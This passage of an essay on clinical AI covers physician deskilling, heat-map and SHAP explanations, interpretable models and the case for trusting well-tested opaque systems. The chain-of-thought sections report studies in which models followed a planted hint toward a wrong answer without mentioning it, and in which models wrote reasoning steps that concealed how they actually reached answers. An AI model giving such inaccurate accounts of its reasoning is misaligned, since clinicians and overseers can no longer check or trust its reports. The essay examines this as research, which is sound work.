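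A longer study at a single Japanese hospital found no decline either. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors for three years in a unit where half the rooms had AI. They compared 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the unit had AI kept improving in the rooms without it, and the weaker ones neither improved nor got worse. Doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss of skill, but a large loss would probably have shown.

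An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the Japanese result as reassuring. A later letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the same data, doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the study did not assign patients at random, so the rooms without AI may instead have received sicker patients. If the letter is right, the harm occurs while doctors are using AI, and measuring their unaided skill would not detect it.

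Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning a result from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. That label still seems fair. Two later studies did not find the effect, but neither tested it in quite the same way. Budzyń and his co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both conditions.

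Over longer periods, people can forget how to do work that a machine has taken over. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their employer removed it, they could no longer do several routine tasks. Nobody has followed doctors who use AI for that long.

### Trainees who start with the machine

The experienced doctors in these studies trained before the software existed. Trainees who have always had it may never acquire the skill, which some writers call never-skilling. According to IT之家, the medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran have argued in the Guardian that this is more dangerous than losing a skill, because doctors who have forgotten how to reason may relearn it, while those who never learned may not be able to. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses and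 learn from the embarrassment of what they had missed, but now they can ask a chatbot for a nearly perfect list.

Never-skilling is also harder to notice than deskilling, because a trainee who has only ever worked with AI has no earlier scores for comparison. *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls deskilling the most visible failure of its kind, since a doctor's scores fall from a level they once reached. It also calls deskilling the easiest to repair in principle, by bringing back the practice that the AI replaced.

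Much of what doctors have written about this is worry, some of it well informed. In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard says AI improves her own practice but she fears for her students. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns that early-career physicians may fail to acquire essential skills, but its evidence is graded as expert opinion. Lenharo cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, though the survey can't show whether they are losing any.

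Experiments outside medicine give some support to the worry that relying on AI weakens skill. Lenharo describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with a particularly wide gap on questions about finding errors. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 problems with or without AI and then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the last three and gave up more often. More people had dropped out of the group without AI, which may have left it with stronger participants, and a second experiment addressed this problem.

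The few studies of medical trainees are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) examined 6,000 colonoscopies by six doctors after their initial training. Those trained with AI had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher than those trained without it, and they spent longer inspecting the bowel. But with only six doctors, one or two talented ones could account for the difference. The result is also evidence against never-skilling only to the extent that the doctors were working without AI during these colonoscopies.

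The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial did benefit from AI, finding polyps in 39.5% of patients with it, up from 31.9% before. After it was removed, the rate was 36.3%, but the doctors who had found more polyps from the start performed most of the examinations in that phase. After the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination, the rate was barely higher than at the start. The first and third phases were about 17 months apart on average, so practice alone might have been expected to bring some improvement. Either the AI hindered learning, or these doctors had already learned most of what practice could teach them. We can't tell which, because the trial had no group that trained for the same period and never used AI.

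Two other studies used AI to teach. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes learners who practised robotic stitching while a system displayed the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed other learners when tested without the guidance. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a trial with 12 radiology residents learning to read breast ultrasound. Average scores were 52 for those who learned with AI, 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

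These systems gave trainees a better idea of how to do the task but still left them to do it, whereas a chatbot that supplies a finished diagnosis does the task for them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a school experiment which suggests that this difference matters. Unrestricted AI improved pupils' practice in mathematics but made them worse than other pupils when they later worked alone, while a version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm. Medical educators should therefore be careful with trials that test students only while they have the AI. In the rheumatology trial by Roemer and colleagues, students with a language model chose the right leading diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The trial measured how well students could use the model, so it does not show how much rheumatology they learned from it.

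### Practising and testing without AI

The usual proposal is to have clinicians sometimes work without the system. Bajaj and Sakran want trainees to handle regular cases without AI, and compare this with the American aviation regulator's advice that pilots sometimes fly without autopilot. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of "AI-off practice" in routine work or simulation. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment.

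Nobody has shown that practising without the AI prevents deskilling. Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". If the AI helps patients, those who come on a practice day miss that benefit. Simulation avoids this problem, though doctors may search more carefully when they know they are taking a test.

Testing individual doctors is harder than it sounds. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% reliably in one doctor, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of noticing a real change, a hospital would need about

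$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.284\times 0.716 + 0.224\times 0.776)}{0.06^2} \approx 820$$

colonoscopies without AI before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A hospital can monitor its doctors as a group in this way, but to find out whether one of them has lost skill it would do better with recorded examinations in which the growths are already known.

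### Knowing that a patient is ill and knowing why

A doctor who kept every practical skill but got correct diagnoses from a system would know what was wrong with each patient, but could still fail to understand why. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so, which you can learn by taking a reliable source's word for it, from understanding why it is so. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), treats this understanding as a set of abilities, which include explaining the matter in your own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case with slightly different facts.

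Heart failure shows how a doctor's understanding is useful. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses it from a breathless patient's records. A doctor who understands the disease knows that fluid builds up in the lungs and legs because the heart is pumping too weakly, and that water tablets help by removing the fluid.

That understanding helps the doctor notice when a case doesn't fit. Fluid from a weak heart usually makes both legs swell, so if only one leg is swollen, the doctor will think of a blood clot, which could also have travelled to the lungs and caused the breathlessness. It also helps with treatment. If the patient starts vomiting, the doctor knows the tablets could now remove too much fluid. And the doctor can explain to the patient why sudden weight gain is a warning, which makes the patient more likely to check their weight every morning.

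Once a doctor has the name of a well-understood disease, and preferably a test that confirms it, they can draw on a century of medical research without knowing how the system reached its answer. A knowledgeable doctor therefore loses less understanding with an opaque diagnosis than with an output that no textbook explains, such as a risk score or a recommendation that depends on how the system weighed one danger against another.

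Opacity also makes it harder to investigate mistakes. If a doctor misses heart failure, colleagues can ask what the doctor noticed and which step went wrong. If an opaque system misses it, engineers can look for patterns across many errors, and may discover that the system does badly on scans from one machine. But they may never learn why it missed the condition in this patient, so they can't be sure they have fixed the cause.

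### What a patient can do with a reason

Doctors owe patients reasons partly because patients can respond to them. For the 75-year-old with the small lung clot, a system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. A doctor who prefers to wait might say, "The clot is small and you have bled before, so I think the drug is more dangerous than the clot." The patient can correct this ("That bleed was from an ulcer, and it healed years ago") or disagree with it ("I would rather risk another bleed than another clot").

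If the doctor follows the system and can say only that it is usually right about patients like this one, the patient has a good reason to believe the recommendation, and some patients will want nothing more. But the patient can't correct the system's reasoning, because nobody can tell whether it gave the patient's old bleed a lot of weight or none. The patient also can't find out whether the system balanced the risks of bleeding and clotting the way they would have chosen.

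Doctors may also struggle to explain their decisions. Experienced clinicians often recognise an illness before they can say how, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that led them to the diagnosis. Those reasons are still useful, because a patient can question them and the doctor can change the plan in response.

The patient loses less when a test can confirm the system's answer, as with Qiu's pancreatic tumour, because the doctor can use the result to explain the treatment. No test can confirm the dose of blood thinner, but the doctor can at least tell the patient that the advice comes from a system nobody can inspect, how often the system has been right for similar people, and what the doctor would have recommended without it.

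### Answers first, explanations later

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, described a wider problem in a 2019 New Yorker essay, *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*. People take on what he calls intellectual debt when they use an answer that works before anyone knows why. Medicine has always done this, for instance with drugs whose mechanism nobody knew, and researchers have often worked out the mechanism later.

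Zittrain worries that machine learning lets people accumulate answers they can't explain much faster than they find the explanations. A system that gives no reasons also gives no warning when it is wrong, so only someone who has formed an independent view of the answer will notice. A hospital with a predictor that works also has less reason to pay for research into why it works.

Gaps in understanding also combine when one system's output becomes another's input. Suppose one system decides which patients get a scan, a second reads the scans and a third recommends treatment, and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be right for about 86% of patients ($0.95^3$). But the errors may not be independent, because the second system's accuracy was measured on patients whom doctors chose to scan, and it may do worse on those the first system selects. Each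 company can therefore publish excellent results for its own product without anyone knowing how well the three work together.

The debt metaphor assumes that there is an explanation to find. Some predictions may rest on thousands of weak associations that don't form an explanation a person could follow, and such a debt can't be repaid. In other cases, an opaque system may prompt research. If software can find a pancreatic tumour on a type of scan that radiologists thought unsuitable, the scan contains information that they had overlooked, and researchers now have reason to look for it.

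### When the categories change

A doctor can also fall behind without forgetting anything. Germenis (2026) argues in *Ontological deskilling* that doctors learn to recognise and treat illness through fairly stable disease categories, and that precision medicine keeps changing those categories by grouping patients by their molecular and statistical features. He uses the term "ontological deskilling" for cases where skills formed around the old categories no longer fit what the doctor has to deal with.

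One of Germenis's examples is minimal residual disease. After treatment for a blood cancer, ordinary tests may show that a patient is in remission while a very sensitive test still detects traces of cancer. The patient is neither clearly ill nor clearly well, and a doctor trained to diagnose diseases as present or absent has to decide what the traces mean. Machine-learning systems create further categories. They may accurately group patients by how they will respond to a drug, but the groups need not match any known cause, any alternative diagnosis a doctor would consider, or anything the patient feels. Germenis calls this thinning of clinical meaning "semantic attenuation".

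In practice, the most important thing missing from a prediction is the cause of the risk. If a system puts a patient in a group with a high risk of dying, the doctor will want to know what would lower that risk. A prediction can be accurate without showing this, because the features that identify the group may not be the ones that cause the harm.

Germenis distinguishes ontological deskilling from ordinary deskilling by how a hospital would test for it. For ordinary deskilling, the hospital checks whether doctors can still do a task without the machine. To detect ontological deskilling, it would check whether they can explain why two patients who once had the same diagnosis now belong in different groups. He offers the concept as a way to notice a problem, but he has not measured it and gives no figures on how common it is.

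This may not be deskilling at all, since medicine has always revised its categories and doctors have always had to keep up. Germenis replies that the revisions now come repeatedly and affect decisions directly, but his own examples suggest that the problem is limited to categories nobody can explain. Doctors no longer treat breast cancer as a single disease, but they could learn the new subtypes because researchers could explain them. One subtype has too much of a protein called HER2, which certain drugs block. If a group exists only because it is useful in an opaque model, there is no such explanation, and a course could teach doctors little beyond the group's name and what to prescribe.

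### Skills that medicine could afford to lose

Medicine has dropped skills before, and patients have often been better off. The surgeon Nabil Chehade gives an example in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). When younger surgeons began training in keyhole and robotic surgery, he worried that they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications using the newer techniques, without opening the abdomen. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly describe what happened in Poland as "skill reallocation". Doctors who no longer have to watch every frame can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what they find.

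Van de Sande and colleagues add that reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". The reply from history therefore holds only if the machine is available when patients need it and somebody can tell when it is failing.

How available it must be depends on how much skill people lose. Let $u_0$ be the doctors' detection rate before they had the machine, $u_1$ their reduced rate without it now, and $m$ their rate with it. If the machine is working for a share $a$ of patients, then patients as a whole are better off than before only if

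$$a > \frac{u_0-u_1}{m-u_1}$$

Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which the same software raised detection by about a fifth. An increase of that size would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4% to about 34.1%. If their unaided rate fell to 22.4%, hospitals would have to use the software for at least 51% of patients to make up for the loss, which most could easily do. But with the software, the Polish doctors achieved a rate of only 25.3%, lower than their unaided rate a few months earlier. If that figure reflects the effect of the AI, patients would have been worse off even if the software had always been on.

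An average also doesn't show how failures happen. A cyberattack can shut down a hospital's computers for weeks, and every doctor there would be out of practice at the same time. The hospital could send screening mammograms elsewhere to be read, since they can wait, but a stroke patient can't, so the doctors on duty need to be able to manage without the machine. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," said Eric Poon, who leads health informatics at Duke Health, at the meeting Tanner reports on.

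Failures are harder to detect in diagnosis than in surgery. A keyhole surgeon who damages a blood vessel will usually see the bleeding on the screen. When the software and the doctor both overlook a growth, no one notices until the patient falls ill, perhaps years later. A hospital could have a small team test the system regularly to detect its failures, and let other doctors' skills fade.

But the team would need correct answers to test against, and for many conditions the only available answer is an experienced doctor's opinion. If those doctors have all learned from the same system, they may share its mistakes, and the test will miss them. A hospital that lets most of its doctors give up a skill therefore has to keep some who still practise it without the system, except where a biopsy or the later course of the illness can provide the answer.

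## Can explanations let a clinician check the system's reasoning?

To help doctors catch errors as they happen, many AI systems attach an explanation to each output, in the hope that a doctor who sees a bad reason will reject the answer. This works only if the explanation matches what the system computed and the doctor can recognise a bad reason. Researchers have tested both conditions and found that one or the other often does not hold.

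### Colouring the image

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) give the heat map as the standard example of a medical AI explanation. A heat map colours the parts of a scan by their importance to the system's output. The simplest kind, a saliency map, colours each point by how much the output would change if that point were slightly brighter.

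The toy network that reads three points on a scan shows how such a map can mislead. For the patient with brightnesses 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, both intermediate units are active, so the effect of each point on $z$, the number behind the score, is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_1} = 4.5, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_2} = 2(-0.8) - 3(1.5) = -6.1, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_3} = -1.7$$

Many saliency maps leave out the minus signs, so the second point would appear brightest. A doctor would probably take it for the suspected tumour, although brightening that point in the original image lowers the score.

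A common method called Grad-CAM avoids this mistake. In its later layers, an image network computes coarse grids of numbers, each of which responds to a different pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the diagnosis's score would rise if that grid were strengthened. It then adds the weighted grids together, discards negative totals and enlarges the result to cover the image. The coloured areas are those that count in favour of the diagnosis. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* notes that, because the grids are coarse, the colour may cover a broad region instead of a precise structure. The review also warns that saliency maps can change substantially after small changes to the image.

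Another method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a blank image, gradually turns it into the real picture, and credits each pixel with its share of the change in score. The result depends on which blank image the engineer chooses. If it is black, a black pixel in the real picture gets no credit, even if the darkness of a mole raised the score.

Even a perfect heat map would show only which parts of the image affected the network's output. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the network may have responded to fluid, an old scar or the edge of a tube, and the map would look the same in all three cases.

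In the few careful tests so far, heat maps have added little to doctors' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone (82.5% correct), then with an AI's prediction (87.7%), and then with a heat map as well (88.5%). The last gain could be due to chance, and since the heat map came last, practice may also have contributed.

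### A heat map over the bones

The best-known test of whether explanations reveal a bad model used deliberately flawed models. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge from written cases and chest X-rays whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to HealthDay (2023), the clinicians assessed two of the nine cases without AI to establish their baseline accuracy.

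For six more cases, the clinicians saw ratings from AI models, three sets from a reasonably accurate model and three from biased ones. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone, The Hospitalist reports. Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI, and their accuracy changed as follows with it.

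| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | up 2.9 points | up 4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | down 11.3 points | down 9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models, and that gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The heat maps may have offered some real protection, but clinicians who saw them still did clearly worse than clinicians with no AI.

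This result is discouraging because the maps accurately showed what the model relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the age-biased model's maps highlighted bones, whose density reveals age, instead of the lungs. Many clinicians accepted the diagnosis even though the highlighted areas were visibly irrelevant to pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Each clinician also saw only a few biased cases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

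Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms have done better, though not consistently. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system that named the features specialists look for in a mole and showed where they were. Doctors trusted the system and their own diagnoses more, but were no more accurate than with the AI's predictions alone. In a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations of this kind. The gain is probably real, but 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations. Unlike a patch of colour on the image, a named feature such as an irregular border gives dermatologists a claim they can check by looking at the mole, whether or not the model used that feature.

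### Dividing up a risk score

Many hospital models work from a list of measurements, and their explanations divide the score among them. Suppose a model puts an 85-year-old with low blood pressure at a 40% risk of dying in hospital. By changing the inputs, an engineer finds that it gives these risks:

| | Normal blood pressure | Low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 5% | 15% |
| 80 or over | 10% | 40% |

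The most popular method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a comparison patient, here a younger one with normal blood pressure, and adds the real patient's features one at a time, in every possible order. Age adds 5 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after blood pressure, so SHAP credits it with the average, 15. Blood pressure adds 10 or 30 points and gets 20. Together they account for the whole rise from 5% to 40%. For $n$ features, the credit for feature $i$ is

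$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ take the patient's values. With 20 features there are more than a million such outputs to compute, so software usually estimates the answer.

LIME, the main alternative, makes many altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the patient. If it counts only copies that differ from this patient in at most one feature, it assigns 25 points to age and 30 to low blood pressure. Both methods' calculations are arithmetically correct, but SHAP divides the patient's whole excess risk among the features, while LIME describes how the risk changes close to this patient. A doctor who sees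 only a bar chart may not know which of these it shows. Sánchez warns that such methods can also contradict one another, and that their results can shift after small changes to the input.

The SHAP chart assigns 20 points of risk to the low blood pressure, but treating the low pressure would not necessarily remove 20 points. In the model, the predicted risk for an equally old patient with normal pressure is 30 points lower. In the real patient, a drug that raises the pressure may not lower the risk at all, because the low pressure may be a sign of an infection that the drug does not treat. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that these methods rank influential features without revealing what association the model has learned between them and the outcome.

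### Reasoning written in plain language

A language model can write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. This is far easier to read than a heat map or a bar chart, and doctors are used to judging reasons in this form. Writing the steps can also improve the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 recent papers on the technique and estimated that 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on the chain of thought as a guide to how the model worked.

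Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer. It can leave out some internal operations, but the conclusion must depend on the steps it lists, and nothing important may be missing. Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because reasoning can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. Researchers have to test for faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect.

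Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. On 100 medical exam questions, each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out the quoted words for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

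*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models and found that deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. In one question about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a genetic syndrome and cited both the baby's facial features and a heart defect. Deleting the heart defect from the question changed its answer, but deleting the facial features did not.

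These percentages probably make the written reasoning look worse than it is. A good doctor who used a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray to diagnose pneumonia would still make that diagnosis if any one of those clues were missing. Redundant clues could also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed right answers less often than wrong ones, which they treat as a paradox. Some models also gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so a changed answer does not always show that the deleted words mattered. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that removing steps helped the models more often than it hurt them, but they compare rates from two different groups of questions, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

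In their other experiment, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points. This experiment is harder to dismiss because the researchers knew what had caused most of the wrong answers and could check whether the explanations mentioned it. ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did, while Claude's did in about half of cases.

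A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could act as the same kind of hint, as the doctors' own diagnoses seem to have done in the trial by Everett and colleagues. If the AI's written reasons leave out that influence, the doctor has no way to notice it.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the largest medical test, covered 14 models, most of them small ones that anyone can download. It altered clinical details such as the severity of an illness or the patient's age. One edit changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same drug, and its written reasoning still addressed the acute form. Across the models, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the written reasoning nor the answer.

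That figure also needs careful interpretation. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A good explanation may also leave out a detail that makes no difference. Two further checks provide stronger evidence. Corrupting the written steps left accuracy about the same, as did asking for an answer without any steps. For these models and questions, the written reasoning seems to have had little effect on accuracy. Larger models may depend on it more in harder cases.

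### Reasons that persuade

An explanation that doesn't help people check an answer may still make them more likely to accept it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph. Participants saw the prediction and its confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar photographs, or a written explanation by a version of GPT-4. The language model received the prediction from another system and wrote reasons for it, so its explanation could not show how that system had reached its answer.

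In the first experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them.

| Added to the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | up 8.6 points | down 14.6 points |
| Heat map | up 9.5 points | down 15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | up 10.9 points | down 17.0 points |
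| Written explanation | up 13.4 points | down 21.1 points |

Adding a written explanation to the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. The explanation therefore raises average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time ($6.5/11.3$). But this is because people follow the AI more often, not because they get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When the AI mistook one harmless mole for a melanoma, its explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match, which sounded plausible and misled people.

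In the second experiment, by contrast, the AI helped the 153 primary care physicians a great deal, and its wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, suggests in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians compare the explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion.

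Another reason may be that the physicians were seldom right without AI, so a wrong prediction had few correct answers to change. They had to name a skin disease from a photograph alone, and their first choice without AI was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy improved least with written explanations, though the difference from the prediction alone could be due to chance. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, which is useful to a doctor deciding when to ask for help.

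*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why visible reasoning encourages deference. In this theory, phrases such as "I initially assumed" make a program resemble a person thinking, so it seems able to hold an opinion. People defer to that opinion if they also believe the system knows more than they do. Users may not even see the model's full reasoning, since some products show a summary written by a smaller model. The paper cites a study in children's medicine in which many clinicians failed to notice that two explanations conflicted. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some clinicians concluded that "the model must know something I don't."

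Their paper reports no new experiment, and the studies of clinicians it draws on mostly used older kinds of explanation. They conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking a model for its reasons. That seems too strong for doctors, who can check a written reason against the patient's record. But finding no factual error does not confirm that the diagnosis is right.

### Models simple enough to follow

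Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models and build interpretable ones. In an interpretable model, the explanation is the computation itself, so the two can't differ. One example is a generalized additive model, which gives each measurement its own curve and adds the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{blood pressure}) + \dots$$

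Here $p$ is the patient's risk. A doctor can see from the blood pressure curve exactly how much a given reading contributes, whatever the patient's age.

This simplicity can make the model less accurate. An additive model fitted to three of the risks in the earlier table (5%, 10% and 15%) would estimate the risk for the old patient with low blood pressure at about 27% instead of 40%, because it cannot represent the extra danger of the combination. The developer could add a term for that pair and keep the model readable, but a model with hundreds of such terms would be hard for anyone to follow.

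Blackman and Veerapen describe the dispute. Rudin denies that deep learning is necessarily more accurate than simpler models. Her supporters add that many models that seem powerful are overfitted to a particular test set, and that building medical knowledge into a simpler model should make it more reliable on other data. Opponents reply that a less accurate medical test causes avoidable illness and death, even if its workings are clear.

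The computer scientist Rich Caruana has described a 1990s project in which a team built several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One readable model contained a rule that asthma lowered the risk. Doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment helped them survive. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided against using it because it might have learned the same rule, or similar ones, that nobody could see. Years later, Caruana and his colleagues built readable additive models for pneumonia that were about as accurate as opaque ones.

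Whether a clinician can check the system's reasoning probably depends on the data. Doctors already understand age and blood pressure, which makes them good inputs for a readable model. A single point in a scan means nothing alone, and a model has to combine thousands of them to produce anything a doctor would recognise. Rudin's group has built networks for mammograms that compare parts of a mass with stored examples and show the doctor which ones the network rates as similar. The network still learns its own measure of similarity, which is much harder to interpret.

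Patients could be better off with the simpler model even where it is less accurate, if doctors caught more of its mistakes. If an opaque model is right for 90% of patients and an interpretable one for 87%, doctors would have to correct at least three more errors per 100 patients with the interpretable model to make up the difference, after subtracting any right answers they changed to wrong ones. But doctors don't always act on a fault they can see, as happened with the clinicians who saw heat maps over the bones.

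### Reading the features inside the network

Some researchers are trying to make opaque models readable. A unit in a large network usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity has no single meaning. Researchers can train a second network to break the units' activity down into a larger set of "features", few of which are active at once, and then look at which inputs activate each one. They can also strengthen or suppress a feature to test whether it affects the output.

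Barez and colleagues describe findings from this work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out steps leading to 4, but a trace of its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. A reader could not have confirmed either discrepancy from the text alone. Barez and colleagues conclude that when a model's written steps are coherent but hide a shortcut, only access to its internals can expose the shortcut.

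Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to medical images. SAE-Rad, a 2024 system for chest X-rays, breaks down a network's activity into features, describes each in writing, and assembles a report from the descriptions. These descriptions are still inferences. A feature that is active on X-rays showing fluid around the lungs may respond to the fluid or to the tubes doctors insert to drain it, and finding out which takes further experiments. A hospital also can't do this work on a commercial model whose internals the company keeps private. For now, these methods can help specialists who have weeks to investigate a model, but not a doctor who must decide about a patient the same day.

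### Which uses explanations serve

Explanations are more useful to the people who build and test a system than to clinicians. A clinician who sees one heat map with colour on the bones may think it odd and move on, but an engineer who sees the same thing on 500 X-rays has good evidence that the model is estimating age. The engineer can then remove the shortcut or retrain the model, and test whether its accuracy on new patients improves. An explanation method that is often wrong about individual patients can still prompt useful experiments like this. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend keeping written reasoning for communication and for monitoring models, as long as anyone who presents it as an account of how a model works tests whether it is faithful.

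Explanations may also help researchers learn about disease. Pierce and colleagues consider this the strongest reason to want them. They think accuracy is usually enough for treating today's patients, but that understanding the causes of disease improves care for future patients.

An explanation is most useful to a doctor at the bedside as a list of things to check. If it cites a test result or an earlier illness, the doctor can look that up, but still can't tell from the explanation whether the system would have given the same advice without that information.

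## Is a good record enough to justify relying on a system nobody can inspect?

A clinician who can't check an AI system's reasoning can still look up how often it has been right. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two main positions. On the Validation View, clinicians may use a system's output if the system has passed the kind of tests that medicine requires of drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, they may use the output only if they have an explanation of why the system produced it. Someone can also reject both views, for instance by holding that clinicians need something beyond a good record, but that it isn't an explanation.

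The case for relying on the record has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that is right most of the time in cases of this kind.
2. Tests can show that a system is reliable even if nobody can follow its computation.
3. Medicine already accepts such evidence for treatments that nobody can explain.
4. Refusing all opaque systems would sometimes mean using less accurate ones, which would harm some patients.
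5. Therefore a doctor may rely on a well-tested system that nobody can inspect.

The claims about reliability and testing are the core of the argument. Proponents also use the comparison with existing treatments to argue that refusing to rely on the system would be inconsistent, and the point about accuracy to argue that refusing would do harm.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard recount it in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022). London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and that they have prescribed lithium to steady moods for half a century though why it works is still uncertain. London concludes that patients should care more about whether something works than about whether their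 doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

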